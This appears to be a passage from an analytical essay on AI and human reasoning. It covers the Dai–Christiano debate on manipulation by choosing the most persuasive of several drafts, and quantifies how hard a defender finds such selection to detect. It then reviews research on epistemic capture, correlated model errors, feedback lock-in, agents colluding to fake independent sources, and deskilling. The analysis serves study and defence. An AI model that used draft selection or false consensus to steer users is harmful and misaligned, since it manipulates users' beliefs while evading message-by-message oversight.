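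Suppose each honest reply shifts the listener's opinion by a random amount, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation s, and the shifts add up. Some shifts go one way and some the other, so they mostly cancel out. After n replies, the opinion will typically be about √n × s from where it began, which for 20 replies is about 4.5s in either direction.

At each turn, the attacker writes eight such replies and sends the most favourable one. The largest of eight draws from a bell curve is on average about 1.4 standard deviations above the mean, so the attacker gains about 1.4s a turn, or about 28s over 20 turns. An attacker who chose between two replies would gain about 0.56s a turn.

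| Turns | Typical wander of honest talk | Average gain, best of 2 replies | Average gain, best of 8 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1s | 0.6s | 1.4s |
| 5 | 2.2s | 2.8s | 7.1s |
| 20 | 4.5s | 11s | 28s |
| 50 | 7.1s | 28s | 71s |

An honest speaker could have sent any of the messages in this attack. Someone who inspected them one at a time would find nothing wrong, because the attacker manipulates by choosing which draft to send, and only the attacker has seen the other drafts.

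Christiano thought a defender would still detect the manipulation. At first it would not know whether a favourable reply was chance or manipulation, but after a few it would notice that the errors kept pushing the same way, and it could treat further replies of that kind as especially harmful. In the illustration, this works well as long as the defender knows that honest replies average zero. After five turns the attacker has gained about 7s, and honest replies would drift that far in that direction in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

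But the defender may not know that honest replies average zero. If the conclusion is correct and there are good arguments for it, honest replies would favour it, perhaps by 1.4s each. Twenty of them would then move the listener by 28s, the same total drift as in the case of manipulation. Christiano himself noted that a defender as capable as the attacker can tell which of two replies does more for a conclusion, but may be unable to tell whether a reply is surprisingly favourable or whether sound deliberation leads that way.

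The defender has other clues, though none seems decisive. The best of eight draws varies less from turn to turn than a single draw does (its standard deviation is about 0.6s), so replies that were too consistently helpful might look suspicious. But the defender would need to know s, and the attacker could weaken this clue by choosing among fewer drafts. The defender could also write a set of honest replies at each turn and check whether the actual replies ranked near the top too often. This would be a strong test if the defender could reproduce what honest people would say on the subject.

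For this reason Christiano thought the attack could succeed only in limited circumstances. Either the right conclusion would have to depend on something that other people know but the target and the target's AI do not, or people would have to want the AI, for safety, to defer to a process that involves others. This probably leaves little room for the attack on most factual questions, but it seems to leave more on ethical ones. Christiano said it is probably more accurate to think of ideal deliberation as something people do together, and people learn from one another what a practice is like for those who live under it. An AI that had to allow for such learning could not dismiss every unexpected argument.

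The illustration almost certainly exaggerates the speed of the attack. When Hackenburg and colleagues selected replies in a similar way in 2025, the selection added at most a few points to the effect of a whole conversation. Real arguments also overlap, and a listener who has already accepted a point shifts less when it is repeated. But if the shifts accumulate at all, the effect of a steady bias grows in proportion to the number of turns, while the effect of chance grows only with the square root of that number. An attacker with years available could therefore use very weak selection.

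The same thing could happen without an attacker. A company that trains an assistant on which replies users found most convincing is also selecting replies by their effect. If users find one kind of conclusion slightly more appealing than another, training on millions of conversations would favour it, even though nobody at the company chose it.

### Filters that block changes of mind

Dai tried to imagine how an automated defence against his attack would work. Christiano's AI might keep a model of what an uncompromised Dai would naturally say, and treat anything far outside that range as a sign that an AI-powered attack had compromised him. But people also change their minds for good reasons, so the model would have to predict how Dai's views would develop if he were left to think and to talk with other uncompromised people.

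He pointed out what this would do to someone whose thinking took an unexpected turn. Before that person sent his new idea to Christiano, his own AI might warn him that the message would make Christiano's AI more suspicious of him and might get him blocked, now or later. It might then ask whether he still wanted to send it. Many people would delete the message. Moral and philosophical progress would then depend more on what the filters expected than on what people thought.

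Such a filter would have classed some of the changes of mind that people now admire most as attacks. Someone who was raised to see slavery as natural, became convinced within a year that it was an outrage, and began to press the point on friends would have fitted the pattern closely. Even a fairly accurate filter could do a lot of damage if unexpected but honest changes of mind outnumber those caused by manipulation. Suppose 1,000 people change their minds unexpectedly, 100 of them because of manipulation. A filter that catches 90% of the manipulated people and wrongly flags 20% of the others would flag 90 manipulated people and 180 honest ones.

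A bad filter could also prevent its own correction. Anyone who noticed the fault would have to persuade others that the filter's model of normal opinion was wrong, which is itself an unexpected claim. The others could not tell whether this person was trying to improve the model or attack it. Dai concluded that if society failed to make these models good enough early on, the failure could become permanent, because people could no longer work together on a better one.

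Christiano preferred to judge a message by what it would do to its reader, rather than model the speaker and guess whether an attacker had compromised them. This would treat eccentrics more fairly, since a strange idea from an honest source would be judged on its content. However, he agreed that in the case Dai had in mind, his proposal would closely resemble Dai's filter. When a message makes an ethical argument that nobody can check, its effect is that the reader accepts a conclusion, so the defender must still ask whether people ought to accept it.

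Christiano also thought that people could avoid much of the problem by putting off moral deliberation. The story covered a short calendar time, and people in it were trying to leave the big moral questions until rapid technological change had ended. Until then, they could tell their AI systems not to treat untrusted messages as evidence about what is good, and use carefully chosen material for any new moral thinking. He was unsure whether people would really wait, or would keep arguing on the internet and tell their AI systems not to protect them from the consequences. He was less concerned about whether communities could recover their trust in one another afterwards.

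Postponement would give everyone some of the protection that a sealed group is meant to give a few people. It seems more practical for private reflection than for public decisions. A parliament that has to decide this year whether AI systems may own property cannot wait for calmer times, and its members cannot avoid hearing arguments about it. Some people also defend themselves by having their AI systems guard their present values against any change, which risks value lock-in.

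### Why Dai thinks the dispute turns on metaphilosophy

The relevant part of metaphilosophy is knowing which ways of reasoning about philosophy people can trust. *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (Dai, 2019) set a demanding standard for solving metaphilosophy, requiring people to understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning.

Such an understanding would let readers check philosophical arguments the way they check mathematical proofs. A reader can check a proof line by line, and it makes no difference who wrote it, what they hoped to gain, or how many other proofs they discarded. Picking the most appealing of eight valid proofs therefore does no harm. Philosophy has no comparable check, so readers judge an argument largely by how convincing they find it, which is the quality an attacker would select for.

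An attacker therefore only has to predict which argument will convince the target. A defender of equal ability can make the same prediction, as Christiano said, but it must also know whether the argument ought to convince. Dai wanted AI systems that could distinguish good arguments from merely persuasive ones, and he thought solving metaphilosophy was one of the two most promising technical approaches. The other was to repair the damage afterwards. An AI with access to idealised versions of humans, or something close to them, could work out what its user would have believed without the corruption and then undo the corruption, using superhuman persuasion of its own if necessary.

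Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, was more hopeful in the comments under *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*. He saw deliberate corruption of people's values mainly as a problem of incentives, which strategy and policy might solve. For accidental corruption, he expected the people overseeing AI systems to worry about their values drifting, so a system that acted on their wishes would try not to corrupt those values. If answering certain questions might corrupt a person, he suggested, the AI could delay asking them while it helped people develop a theory of how values become corrupted. If metaphilosophy needed solving, people and AI systems could work on it together, which should be easier than solving it now.

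Dai doubted that the help would arrive in time. Metaphilosophy is itself a philosophical problem, so AI systems built by people who had made little progress on it might not help much, especially compared with how much they would speed up technology. Companies competing for customers would also have to give users what they asked for, including users who cared little about getting philosophy right. Giving control to a few careful overseers would avoid that, but the tremendous power this gave them could itself corrupt them. Shah was not convinced that the gap between technology and philosophy would grow faster with AI than without it. He thought humans were only just capable of philosophical progress, which might leave AI more room to improve on them, though he called this intuition fragile and probably wrong.

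Much therefore depends on how good AI systems become at philosophy. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog gives reasons to think they could do it well, but grants that answers to philosophical questions are generally unverifiable and that this is the largest part of the challenge. Dai has since become less hopeful that a single system could be both aligned and highly competent at philosophy. He argues in *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* that good alignment research seems to require a correct understanding of the nature of values, but nobody has settled what values are, so the right attitude for now appears to be confusion or uncertainty. He is still unsure how far this argument should change his expectations. If it holds, a defending AI could be fully loyal and still fail to see what was wrong with a clever argument.

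People might not accept even a correct theory of philosophical reasoning. Dai has proposed what he calls metaphilosophical paternalism, in which AI systems use a true theory of this kind to correct errors in people's philosophical reasoning. Another participant in that discussion feared that many people would judge any such theory by whether it contradicted their existing beliefs, and that the only way to persuade them might be to use tactics that could equally well persuade them of something false. Dai replied that a good theory might attract even people whose beliefs it overturned, much as people today rarely dispute what counts as correct mathematics. He thought it plausible that no good theory exists, but found this strange, because it would mean that in most of philosophy nobody could say how good an argument is, even with unlimited time. In Christiano's model, X might then not exist,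 and the defending AI would have nothing to estimate.

Dai returned to these questions in a 2026 podcast interview with Fin Moorhouse of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They discussed whether people need to solve metaphilosophy before trusting AI systems with crucial questions about the long-run future, and whether the wisdom of leading systems must lag dangerously behind their ability in coding, mathematics and science. They also discussed how worried people should be about superhuman persuasion, and whether a good future requires philosophers to come to agree or only well-designed institutions. If institutions are enough, a society could survive a good deal of manipulation by keeping its decisions open to revision. In another episode, Forethought discussed whether people could tell that an AI was better than any human at philosophy, given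 how hard it is to evaluate work beyond one's own level.

### Comparing chatbots with deliberative polls

Nobody has a theory of good deliberation, but researchers can at least compare AI influence with a process that many people accept. The political scientist James Fishkin developed one such process, the deliberative poll, in the 1980s. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens and give them balanced briefing material. The participants discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts, and then the organisers survey them again. The change between the surveys is an estimate of how public opinion would move if people had the time and information to think. In Christiano's terms, the resulting opinion is still an X', but one formed under unusually good conditions.

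*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compared those changes with what happens when people talk to chatbots. The researchers took 65 policy proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023, on subjects such as voting rules, climate policy, taxes and the behaviour of chatbots. They recruited 4,088 Americans and assigned each to one of six widely used language models, among them OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three quarters of the participants discussed their assigned policy topic with the model, and the rest talked to it about travel. The researchers asked participants to treat the model as a discussion partner, and did not tell the models to persuade anyone.

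About 44% of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. On a scale from 0 to 10, answers moved by an average of 0.94 points on the general political questions and 1.30 points on the questions about chatbots. Proposals that gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support after the conversations. The association was statistically significant for both the political questions (p = 0.02) and the chatbot questions (p = 0.01). The researchers found no sign of it among people who had talked about travel, so neither talking to a chatbot nor answering the same questions twice seems to explain it.

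In the deliberative polls, opinions moved closer together and the gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed. After the chatbot conversations, the party gap had not narrowed and opinions were slightly more spread out. This increase in spread was not significantly larger than in the travel group (p = 0.07), so discussing politics with a chatbot may not have caused it. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may tell people what they want to hear more than political opponents do, but did not test this.

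These results count against the view that today's assistants, left to themselves, generally push people away from where informed discussion would take them. A comparison like this could also serve as a warning. If next year's version of a popular assistant began moving users against the direction of the polls, especially on questions where its maker stood to gain, researchers would have a clear reason to investigate. They wouldn't need to agree on which policies are right, which is an advantage when the subject is politics.

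The test is much weaker against the attack Dai described. It averages results over many people and proposals, so a system could match the polls on most questions and push hard on a few, or on one influential person. The conversations lasted about ten minutes, and participants sent an average of 6.6 messages, whereas Dai's attacker has no time limit. Hewitt and colleagues also caution that a model may reach the same result as a poll by quite different means, and they do not recommend the benchmark as a training target. Training a model to pass could produce one that behaved well only on the 65 proposals.

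A mismatch would not prove manipulation either. Organisers of deliberative polls choose the experts and write the briefing material, and they can make mistakes. A model that supplied a relevant fact missing from the briefing might rightly move people away from the poll's result. Hewitt and colleagues therefore recommend investigating large differences case by case. For a question about tax rates, investigators could look for the missing fact. For a question about what people owe to future generations, there may be no such fact, and investigators would have to decide which arguments were better, which the polls were supposed to let them avoid.

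The polls also go out of date. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration and many other issues because the relevant information had changed in the few years since the last poll, and they expect many of the questions they kept to need fresh data soon. But the people who take part in a new poll, and the experts who brief them, will bring whatever they have absorbed from AI systems. If everyone's views had shifted the same way, the poll results and the chatbots' answers could match closely and both be wrong.

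## Epistemic capture and the loss of outside checks

Epistemic capture occurs when every source that people could check their beliefs against shares the same possible error or the same controller. One example is a deliberative poll whose participants and experts have all absorbed the same AI influence. Comparing such sources can't reveal an error they all share, just as comparing clocks set by one radio signal can't reveal that the signal is ten minutes slow.

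A population could fall into epistemic capture without anyone persuading it of anything, simply by losing its independent sources of information. Its beliefs could stay the same and might even be true, but if they were false, or became false as the world changed, nobody would find out.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a related danger, epistemic erosion, in which the ways people form, verify and pass on knowledge slowly get worse. It contrasts erosion with censorship and propaganda, whose workings people can usually identify, and argues that the harm comes from the combined effect of many AI products. Epistemic capture is narrower, since a society full of nonsense could suffer badly from erosion and still have plenty of independent sources, if people could find them.

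Capture also varies by subject. People who ask one assistant about everything will still find out whether its recipes work. They are much less likely to discover a mistake in its account of a distant war, and on questions of value they may have only other people's judgement to compare its answers with.

### A state, a market and a community

Suppose a government controls the only assistant in use, and people rely on it for news, schooling and legal advice. This would be epistemic capture even if the assistant were accurate today, because the government could change an answer tomorrow and people would have no other source to check it against. The capture would be incomplete, since citizens could still check some claims from their own experience, such as the price of bread, and some could ask relatives abroad.

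An assistant can close more of these gaps than a censored newspaper can, because people also use assistants to judge other sources. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* summarises the 2026 Digital News Report of the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre. Among people who use chatbots for news, 33% use them to check the reliability of news sources, and this use ranks especially high in places with little press freedom, such as Hong Kong and Turkey. A foreign chatbot may be the best check people there have. A government that took control of it would control both the news and the means of checking it.

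A market with three competing assistants has no single controller, and users can compare answers, but comparing reveals less when the assistants make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If they had picked among the wrong answers at random, they would have agreed a third of the time. In a second collection of 349 models, the rate of agreement was 42%, compared with about 13% expected by chance.

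Models from the same company agreed more. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Competition to build the best assistant may therefore make each assistant more accurate but less useful for checking its rivals.

Some of this agreement may come from the questions, because certain wrong answers tempt everyone and answer keys contain mistakes. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) lists flawed questions, shared training biases and shared misconceptions as possible explanations for a similar pattern. It compared OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with three of Anthropic's Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. All four models got six of the questions wrong, and where GPT-4.1 and a Claude model chose the same wrong answer, both tended to be confident. The sample is small, and one comparison, based on only 12 shared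 wrong answers, is not statistically significant. The three-assistant market probably counts as capture only where the assistants make the same errors and people have stopped consulting anything else. Such capture would be harder to notice than the state's monopoly, because people would feel they had a choice.

In the third case, a community trusts only its own AI filter to decide which outside messages are safe to read. Its members may have chosen the filter freely and for good reasons, and the rest of the world still has independent sources, so only the community is captured. One test for capture here is whether a true report of a fault in the filter would reach the members. If the filter treats criticism of itself as manipulation, as Dai feared, it would block the report.

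From its members' point of view, a sealed group would also meet the definition of epistemic capture, since they could check their beliefs only against one another. But their errors would probably differ from those of people outside.

### AI systems as gatekeepers to sources

Search engines traditionally returned a list of sources, and the user compared them. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI as an extension of the mind, describes a shift from search engines to "oracles", which collect, filter and combine the sources into one fluent answer. The user no longer sees where the sources disagree. According to The Decoder, 4% of respondents across 27 markets say they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original sources, compared with 19% for search engines.

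Some sources may close if few people visit them. The Nation Thailand's *Social media overtakes news websites as AI reshapes global media* (2026) cites data from the analytics company Chartbeat showing that Google Search traffic to more than 2,500 news websites fell by 33% in the year to November 2025. The Reuters Institute did not conclude that AI alone was responsible. But a newspaper that goes bankrupt does not return when readers want to check other sources again, so this loss could outlast the habit that caused it.

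A gatekeeper can also change what people see without intending to. *Invisible Source Skew* (Klonick and DiResta, 2026) describes how routine product decisions at AI companies alter which sources reach the public. Between mid-July and early August 2026, the discussion site Reddit supplied about 3.8% of the citations in ChatGPT's search answers, according to the analytics firm Promptwatch. By mid-August its share had fallen to about 0.5%, and nobody outside OpenAI knows why. An obscure change to Google Search may have caused a similar fall in September 2025, though analysts doubted that it explained the whole drop. Reddit is one of the largest open archives of ordinary people's conversation, and most ChatGPT users had no way of knowing that their answers cited it less often.

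A source can also deteriorate while people and AI systems continue to rely on it. In October 2025, xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by AI. Klonick and DiResta report that it appears not to have updated any articles since 24 April 2026, and that more than 13,000 suggested corrections are waiting in a queue that apparently nobody monitors. An independent analysis estimated that AI systems had linked to Grokipedia in about 356,000 citations. Wikipedia contains errors too, but anyone can see each edit and the argument behind it. Someone who reads an assistant's answer may not know that it relies on Grokipedia, let alone that Grokipedia's errors may no longer be corrected.

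A reader of Kokotajlo's essay *Persuasion Tools*, discussed below, pointed out that people trust a conclusion more when they reach it through their own research, even if a gatekeeper chose what they found. The research then makes them more confident without making them more independent.

So far, few people depend on chatbots for news. The share who use them for news each week rose from 7% to 10% worldwide in a year, but only 1% call them their main source. Tobitt (2026), in *Publishing trends for 2026*, notes that use did not grow in the UK or the US. She also reports that the share of people who get news only from platforms such as social media and video sites has risen from 6% to 12%. These people already depend on companies to choose what they see, even if they never use a chatbot.

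### When copies look like confirmation

Careful readers look for several sources, but ten articles that repeat one social media post count as one source. AI systems make such copies easy to produce and hard to recognise. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, cite an estimate that AI wrote all or part of about 9% of US news articles. Later AI systems read those articles in training or when they look something up.

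The Google researchers imagine an AI agent that has to report on the mood of the market. It collects social media posts, finds a fictional story about a company on the edge of collapse, and reports it as news. Other AI systems read the report and spread it. Someone who then checks the story finds many accounts that appear independent. The story might even come true if investors believe it and sell their shares. Agents with access to trading systems could make a false prediction come true in the same way.

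Marchal and colleagues also warn that agents might collude to produce material that seems to come from several independent sources. Agents that share training data could create the same false consensus without colluding. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) argues that agreement among such agents may provide little independent evidence, and that rapid communication between them can amplify an early mistake.

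A standard formula from statistics shows how little the extra agreement may be worth. Suppose n sources are equally accurate and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Averaging them is then as good as averaging this many independent sources:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If sources have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, three are worth 1.5 independent ones, ten about 1.8, and a thousand just under 2. Adding more sources of the same kind never raises the total above 2, but adding one unrelated source of equal quality does.

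*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* proposes that AI reviewers record their assessments before seeing one another's, and that institutions choose reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different families of models. Recording assessments separately should stop reviewers from copying each other. Choosing different models will help less than it seems to if the best models from rival companies make the same mistakes. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake, so it overrated models that were less accurate than itself.

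### Retreat into trusted bubbles

People who cannot tell honest arguments from manipulation may stop listening to strangers. *Persuasion Tools* (Kokotajlo, 2020) opens with an exchange in which Dai imagines systems that could produce the most convincing argument for any conclusion and any audience. Another participant asks whether most people already live in that world, and so ignore clever arguments and look for signs that the speaker belongs to their own group. This may be sensible for each person, but if everyone does it, a group that is wrong can no longer learn from outsiders who know better.

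Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, described his essay as speculation. He had in mind tools such as systems that test which messages work, feeds that choose what people read, chatbots that argue, and "coaches" that tell a human persuader what to say next. He thought AI might favour persuaders over their targets because it learns from millions of conversations and gets results quickly. Earlier propagandists, in his view, learned slowly enough that the public had time to recognise their methods.

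He expected persuasion tools to improve gradually and defences to improve too, so that collective reasoning would get worse, but not massively. Even a moderate decline could be serious, he argued, because of its timing. A society that reasons less well is slower to notice and solve problems, including the problem of making AI safe. The decline might also occur inside the small community that works on AI risk, or among the people it needs to convince. People may lose the ability to prevent an AI takeover well before any system takes control, and worse reasoning uses up some of the time they have left to act.

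Kokotajlo also expected ideologies to use persuasion tools to keep their own members faithful. He thought this would probably lead to fewer, stronger ideologies with fewer internal splits, because larger movements would have more money and data. A reader suggested instead that the number of ideologies might stay the same while each became harder to leave, and that sources trusted by several camps would become rarer. Both outcomes would bring people closer to capture. In the first, most people would share a few controllers, and in the second, each camp would resemble the community with its own filter.

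Another reader doubted that reasoning would decline, and argued that new media such as print and radio began under the control of a few political interests and became more truthful as other voices joined. Kokotajlo replied that science and business seem to move towards the truth over time, but religion and politics do not. He also believed that collective reasoning had worsened over the previous decade, though this was an impression and he offered no measurements. His point about timing still partly holds, because a bad first decade could cover the whole interval even if the truth eventually prevails.

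*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, includes this retreat in epistemic disruption, its term for the effect of advanced AI on how people reason alone and together. They worry about both successful persuasion and stubbornness. People who know that an AI can argue for anything may dismiss every unfamiliar argument, much as people who know about faked images can dismiss any image from a source they don't recognise. Society might then ignore true and important discoveries, including those made by AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse also fear that AI could help people search for ideologies that spread well because they teach believers to explain away contrary evidence.

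Surveys offer only indirect evidence that people are retreating to familiar news sources. Advanced Television's *Trust in news hits record low* (2026) reports that trust in news is at its lowest since the Reuters Institute began measuring it in 2015, though people still largely trust the providers they know best. Such a retreat would produce roughly this pattern. But many respondents simply disliked how publishers covered subjects such as immigration and inflation, and support for impartial news remained high.

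### The loop between users and models

AI systems learn from what people write and then influence what people write next. Yang, Casper and colleagues (*AI Epistemic Risks*, 2026) treat such feedback loops as a danger separate from persuasion. They say that loops between humans and AI, and between AI systems, already make ideas more uniform and may eventually fragment societies.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) models how a feedback loop between an AI and its users could leave a population confidently wrong without anyone lying. In the model, users try to estimate one quantity, such as the true effect of a medicine. At each step, each user makes a new measurement with some random error, and an AI combines all the users' current beliefs and reports the result to them. The users treat the report as independent evidence, although it already contains their own earlier beliefs,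 so they count the same evidence twice. The AI then includes their increased confidence in its next report.

Whether this does lasting harm depends on three numbers: how many users there are (N − 1, since the AI is one of the N participants), how much weight the AI gives each user's belief (λ₁), and how much weight each user gives the AI's report (λ₂). A weight of 1 means treating the other party as just as trustworthy as oneself. Each trip around the loop multiplies the weight of old opinion by

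(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

If the product is below 1, new measurements eventually outweigh old opinion and everyone converges on the truth. If it is above 1, the weight of old opinion grows exponentially while the weight of new measurements grows only steadily, so early errors persist indefinitely. In 15 simulations on each side of the threshold, the group's belief converged on the truth at 0.9 and settled on a false value every time at 1.1.

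Qiu and colleagues call this a fairly weak condition, because with 100 users the product exceeds 1 as soon as both weights exceed 0.1. They add that people tend to give each voice less weight in a larger group. This matters because if the AI treated all its users as one average person, λ₁ would be 1/(N − 1) and the product would equal λ₂. The loop would then amplify old opinion only if users trusted the AI more than themselves. The result also doesn't establish how large the permanent error is, so a population could become locked into a belief that is nearly right.

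The researchers next replaced the equations with conversation. They had 100 copies of a small OpenAI model play people with opinions taken from an internet debating forum, on subjects such as whether population decline would benefit the young. Another copy played a trusted authority that saw everyone's opinion and announced a summary. On all four subjects, the opinions converged near one end of a scale from 0 to 1. In one run, they began in two opposing clusters with an average near 0.5 and ended around 0.9. However, the same model played every part and had instructions to trust the authority, so the simulated people had much more in common than a real population. They also received no new evidence from the world, which Qiu and colleagues say better simulations should include.

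For evidence about real users, they used WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 people and versions of ChatGPT over about a year. They measured how varied the concepts in people's messages were, focusing on concepts related to morality, politics or religion. If the loop exists, variety should fall, and it should fall faster when a new version trained on more recent human data replaces an old one.

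The evidence for the first prediction was mixed. The variety of value-related concepts fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of the cheaper GPT-3.5 Turbo. The evidence for the second was stronger. On the main measure, the trend in variety turned downwards at all three version changes for which the researchers had data, although the result for one of them was less clear on other measures. When the researchers followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for differences between them, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

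A sudden change of trend on the day of an update is more informative than a slow decline, because most other influences change gradually. It still doesn't establish the cause, and Qiu and colleagues say they are not certain why the drops occurred. A new version might be better at certain tasks and attract more messages about them. The measure also counts the concepts people mention, which can become less varied even if their beliefs don't. The researchers suggest randomised experiments, for example with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for some users, and think AI companies are best placed to run large ones.

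### What one outside source is worth

The numbers in this illustration are invented, but they show why the last few independent sources matter so much. Suppose a population shares an error, and each year the error shrinks by the fraction

0.2 × (1 − m)

where m is the share of the evidence people use that only repeats what they already believe. If all the evidence is new, m is 0 and the error shrinks by 20% a year. If all of it repeats current belief, m is 1 and the error never shrinks.

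| Share of evidence that repeats current belief (m) | Error corrected each year | Years to halve the error | Error left after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 3 | under 1% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 7 | 4% |
| 0.9 | 2% | 34 | 55% |
| 0.95 | 1% | 69 | 74% |
| 1 | none | never | 100% |

Suppose people consult 20 sources and give each the same weight. If ten are independent, m is 0.5 and the error halves in about 7 years. Making an eleventh source independent would shorten this by about eight months. If only one is independent, m is 0.95 and the error takes about 69 years to halve. Making a second source independent would cut that to 34 years, but if the only independent source lost its independence, the error would stop shrinking.

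An outside source can also lose most of its value, without changing, when repeating sources multiply. If the 19 repeating sources become 199 and people still weight every source equally, m rises to 0.995 and the error takes about 690 years to halve. Cheap AI-written text could have this effect even if it were at least as accurate as what people already believed.

The illustration assumes that people give the outside source its full weight and that its evidence points towards the truth. If they dismiss it as quaint, m does not change. In the illustration, any new evidence eventually corrects the error, but in the model by Qiu and colleagues, a strong enough loop can overwhelm that evidence.

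### Using AI to restore the checks

AI could also supply new evidence, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect its overall effect on reasoning to be positive. They say AI systems could help by checking facts and arguments, adding missing context to popular claims, and discussing a question for as long as someone wanted. In one experiment they cite, short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted a couple of months. AI systems could also make forecasts and advise on policy, ethics and long-term strategy.

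Forecasting is the most promising of these as a protection against capture. People can check a forecast against an election result or a harvest without AI's help, so a system can earn trust without relying on other systems' agreement. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that this trust could extend to subjects that are harder to verify. That step is much less secure, because a good record on elections is little evidence that a system is right about ethics.

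They also assume that customers will prefer honest and reliable models, so competition will favour honesty. This should work where customers can detect dishonesty, but people in the 2026 persuasion experiments could hardly do so. Yang and colleagues likewise think AI could improve reasoning more than any earlier tool, but that this will not happen by default.

Marchal and colleagues argue that an AI system worth trusting as a source should demonstrate competence in the subject, admit the limits of its knowledge, and state its evidence and the conditions under which its conclusion would fail, so that others can prove it wrong. They also propose signed records of who made each piece of content, with which system and on whose authority. These records would address false consensus, because a reader could see when ten reports came from one agent. The researchers acknowledge serious difficulties.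 A model's explanation of its reasoning may be made up afterwards, detailed explanations can make people trust a system too much, and governments could use the signed records to watch their citizens.

Their proposal for "knowledge sanctuaries" comes closest to a sealed group. These would be protected collections of scientific, historical and cultural knowledge, vetted by humans and maintained by libraries, universities and heritage organisations. A sanctuary would cost far less than a sealed group, and nobody would have to live in it. People could use it to expose false accounts of the past, but someone would still have to judge questions that arose after its contents were written.

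## Loss of independent human judgement

Human judgement is a useful check on AI only if it doesn't share AI's errors. People could lose this independence if they become unable to judge without AI, if they still can but stop bothering, or if they judge for themselves but all reach similar answers. A helpful assistant could cause any of these.

### Losing the ability to judge without AI

Some of the most direct evidence about experienced professionals comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish clinics that introduced an AI detection tool in late 2021. Each doctor had already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the tool arrived,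 they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without the tool, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The clinics switched the tool on and off by date, so the doctors still did about half their examinations without it. If the tool caused the fall, frequent practice without AI did not prevent it.

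But the tool may not have been the cause, or not the only one. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the clinics used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, and busier doctors may look less carefully. The two clinics with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest falls, possibly in part because their first period was unusually good. Budzyń and colleagues still found a decline after adjusting for the patients' age and sex, but they call for randomised trials before anyone generalises from it.

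*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) reports that, unlike in the Polish study, detection without computer assistance did not decline over three years at a single centre. The centre installed a detection system in half of its examination rooms, and the researchers compared 4,712 matched patients. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas seemed to improve in the rooms without the system, while weaker ones stayed about the same. This study is also observational, but it covers a much longer period than the Polish one. Together, the two studies leave it uncertain whether experienced doctors lose this skill.

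The evidence is somewhat stronger for people who are still learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomised trial for the AI company Anthropic with 52 programmers who had never used a particular Python library. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it, and half could ask an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group scored about 4 points lower out of 27, a gap that Shen and Tamkin put at 17%, and had not finished the tasks significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill people would need to supervise an AI programmer.

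How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the AI users into six groups. Average quiz scores ranged from 24% to 39% in the three groups that relied on the assistant to write or repair their code, and from 65% to 86% in the three that asked for explanations or only asked about concepts. Each group had only two to seven members. People also chose their own approach, so the more curious programmers might have learned more anyway. Each session took about an hour, whereas people usually build professional skills over months or years.

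An earlier experiment found no such loss. In *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), beginners who had trained with a code generator did about as well without it as those who had trained alone. A week later they did slightly better, though the difference was not statistically significant. The beginners had to modify code by hand during training, which may have kept them from leaving all of the work to the generator.

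AI help can also make people less willing to try. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave people fraction problems. Some people had OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar, which was removed without warning for the last three problems. In the second, better controlled experiment, which analysed 585 people, the AI group solved 71% of the last three problems, compared with 77% for the others. The AI group also skipped more problems, 10% compared with 7%, but this difference could easily be due to chance. The first experiment found larger gaps in both measures, but its exclusion rules may have left weaker participants in the AI group.

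About 61% of the AI users in the second experiment said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems and skipped 13%, although they had done as well as everyone else on an initial test. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as the people who had no AI. As in the programming trial, participants chose how to use the assistant. The session lasted about 15 minutes, and they had no financial reason to get the answers right, so some may simply have lost interest when they could no longer get answers from the assistant.

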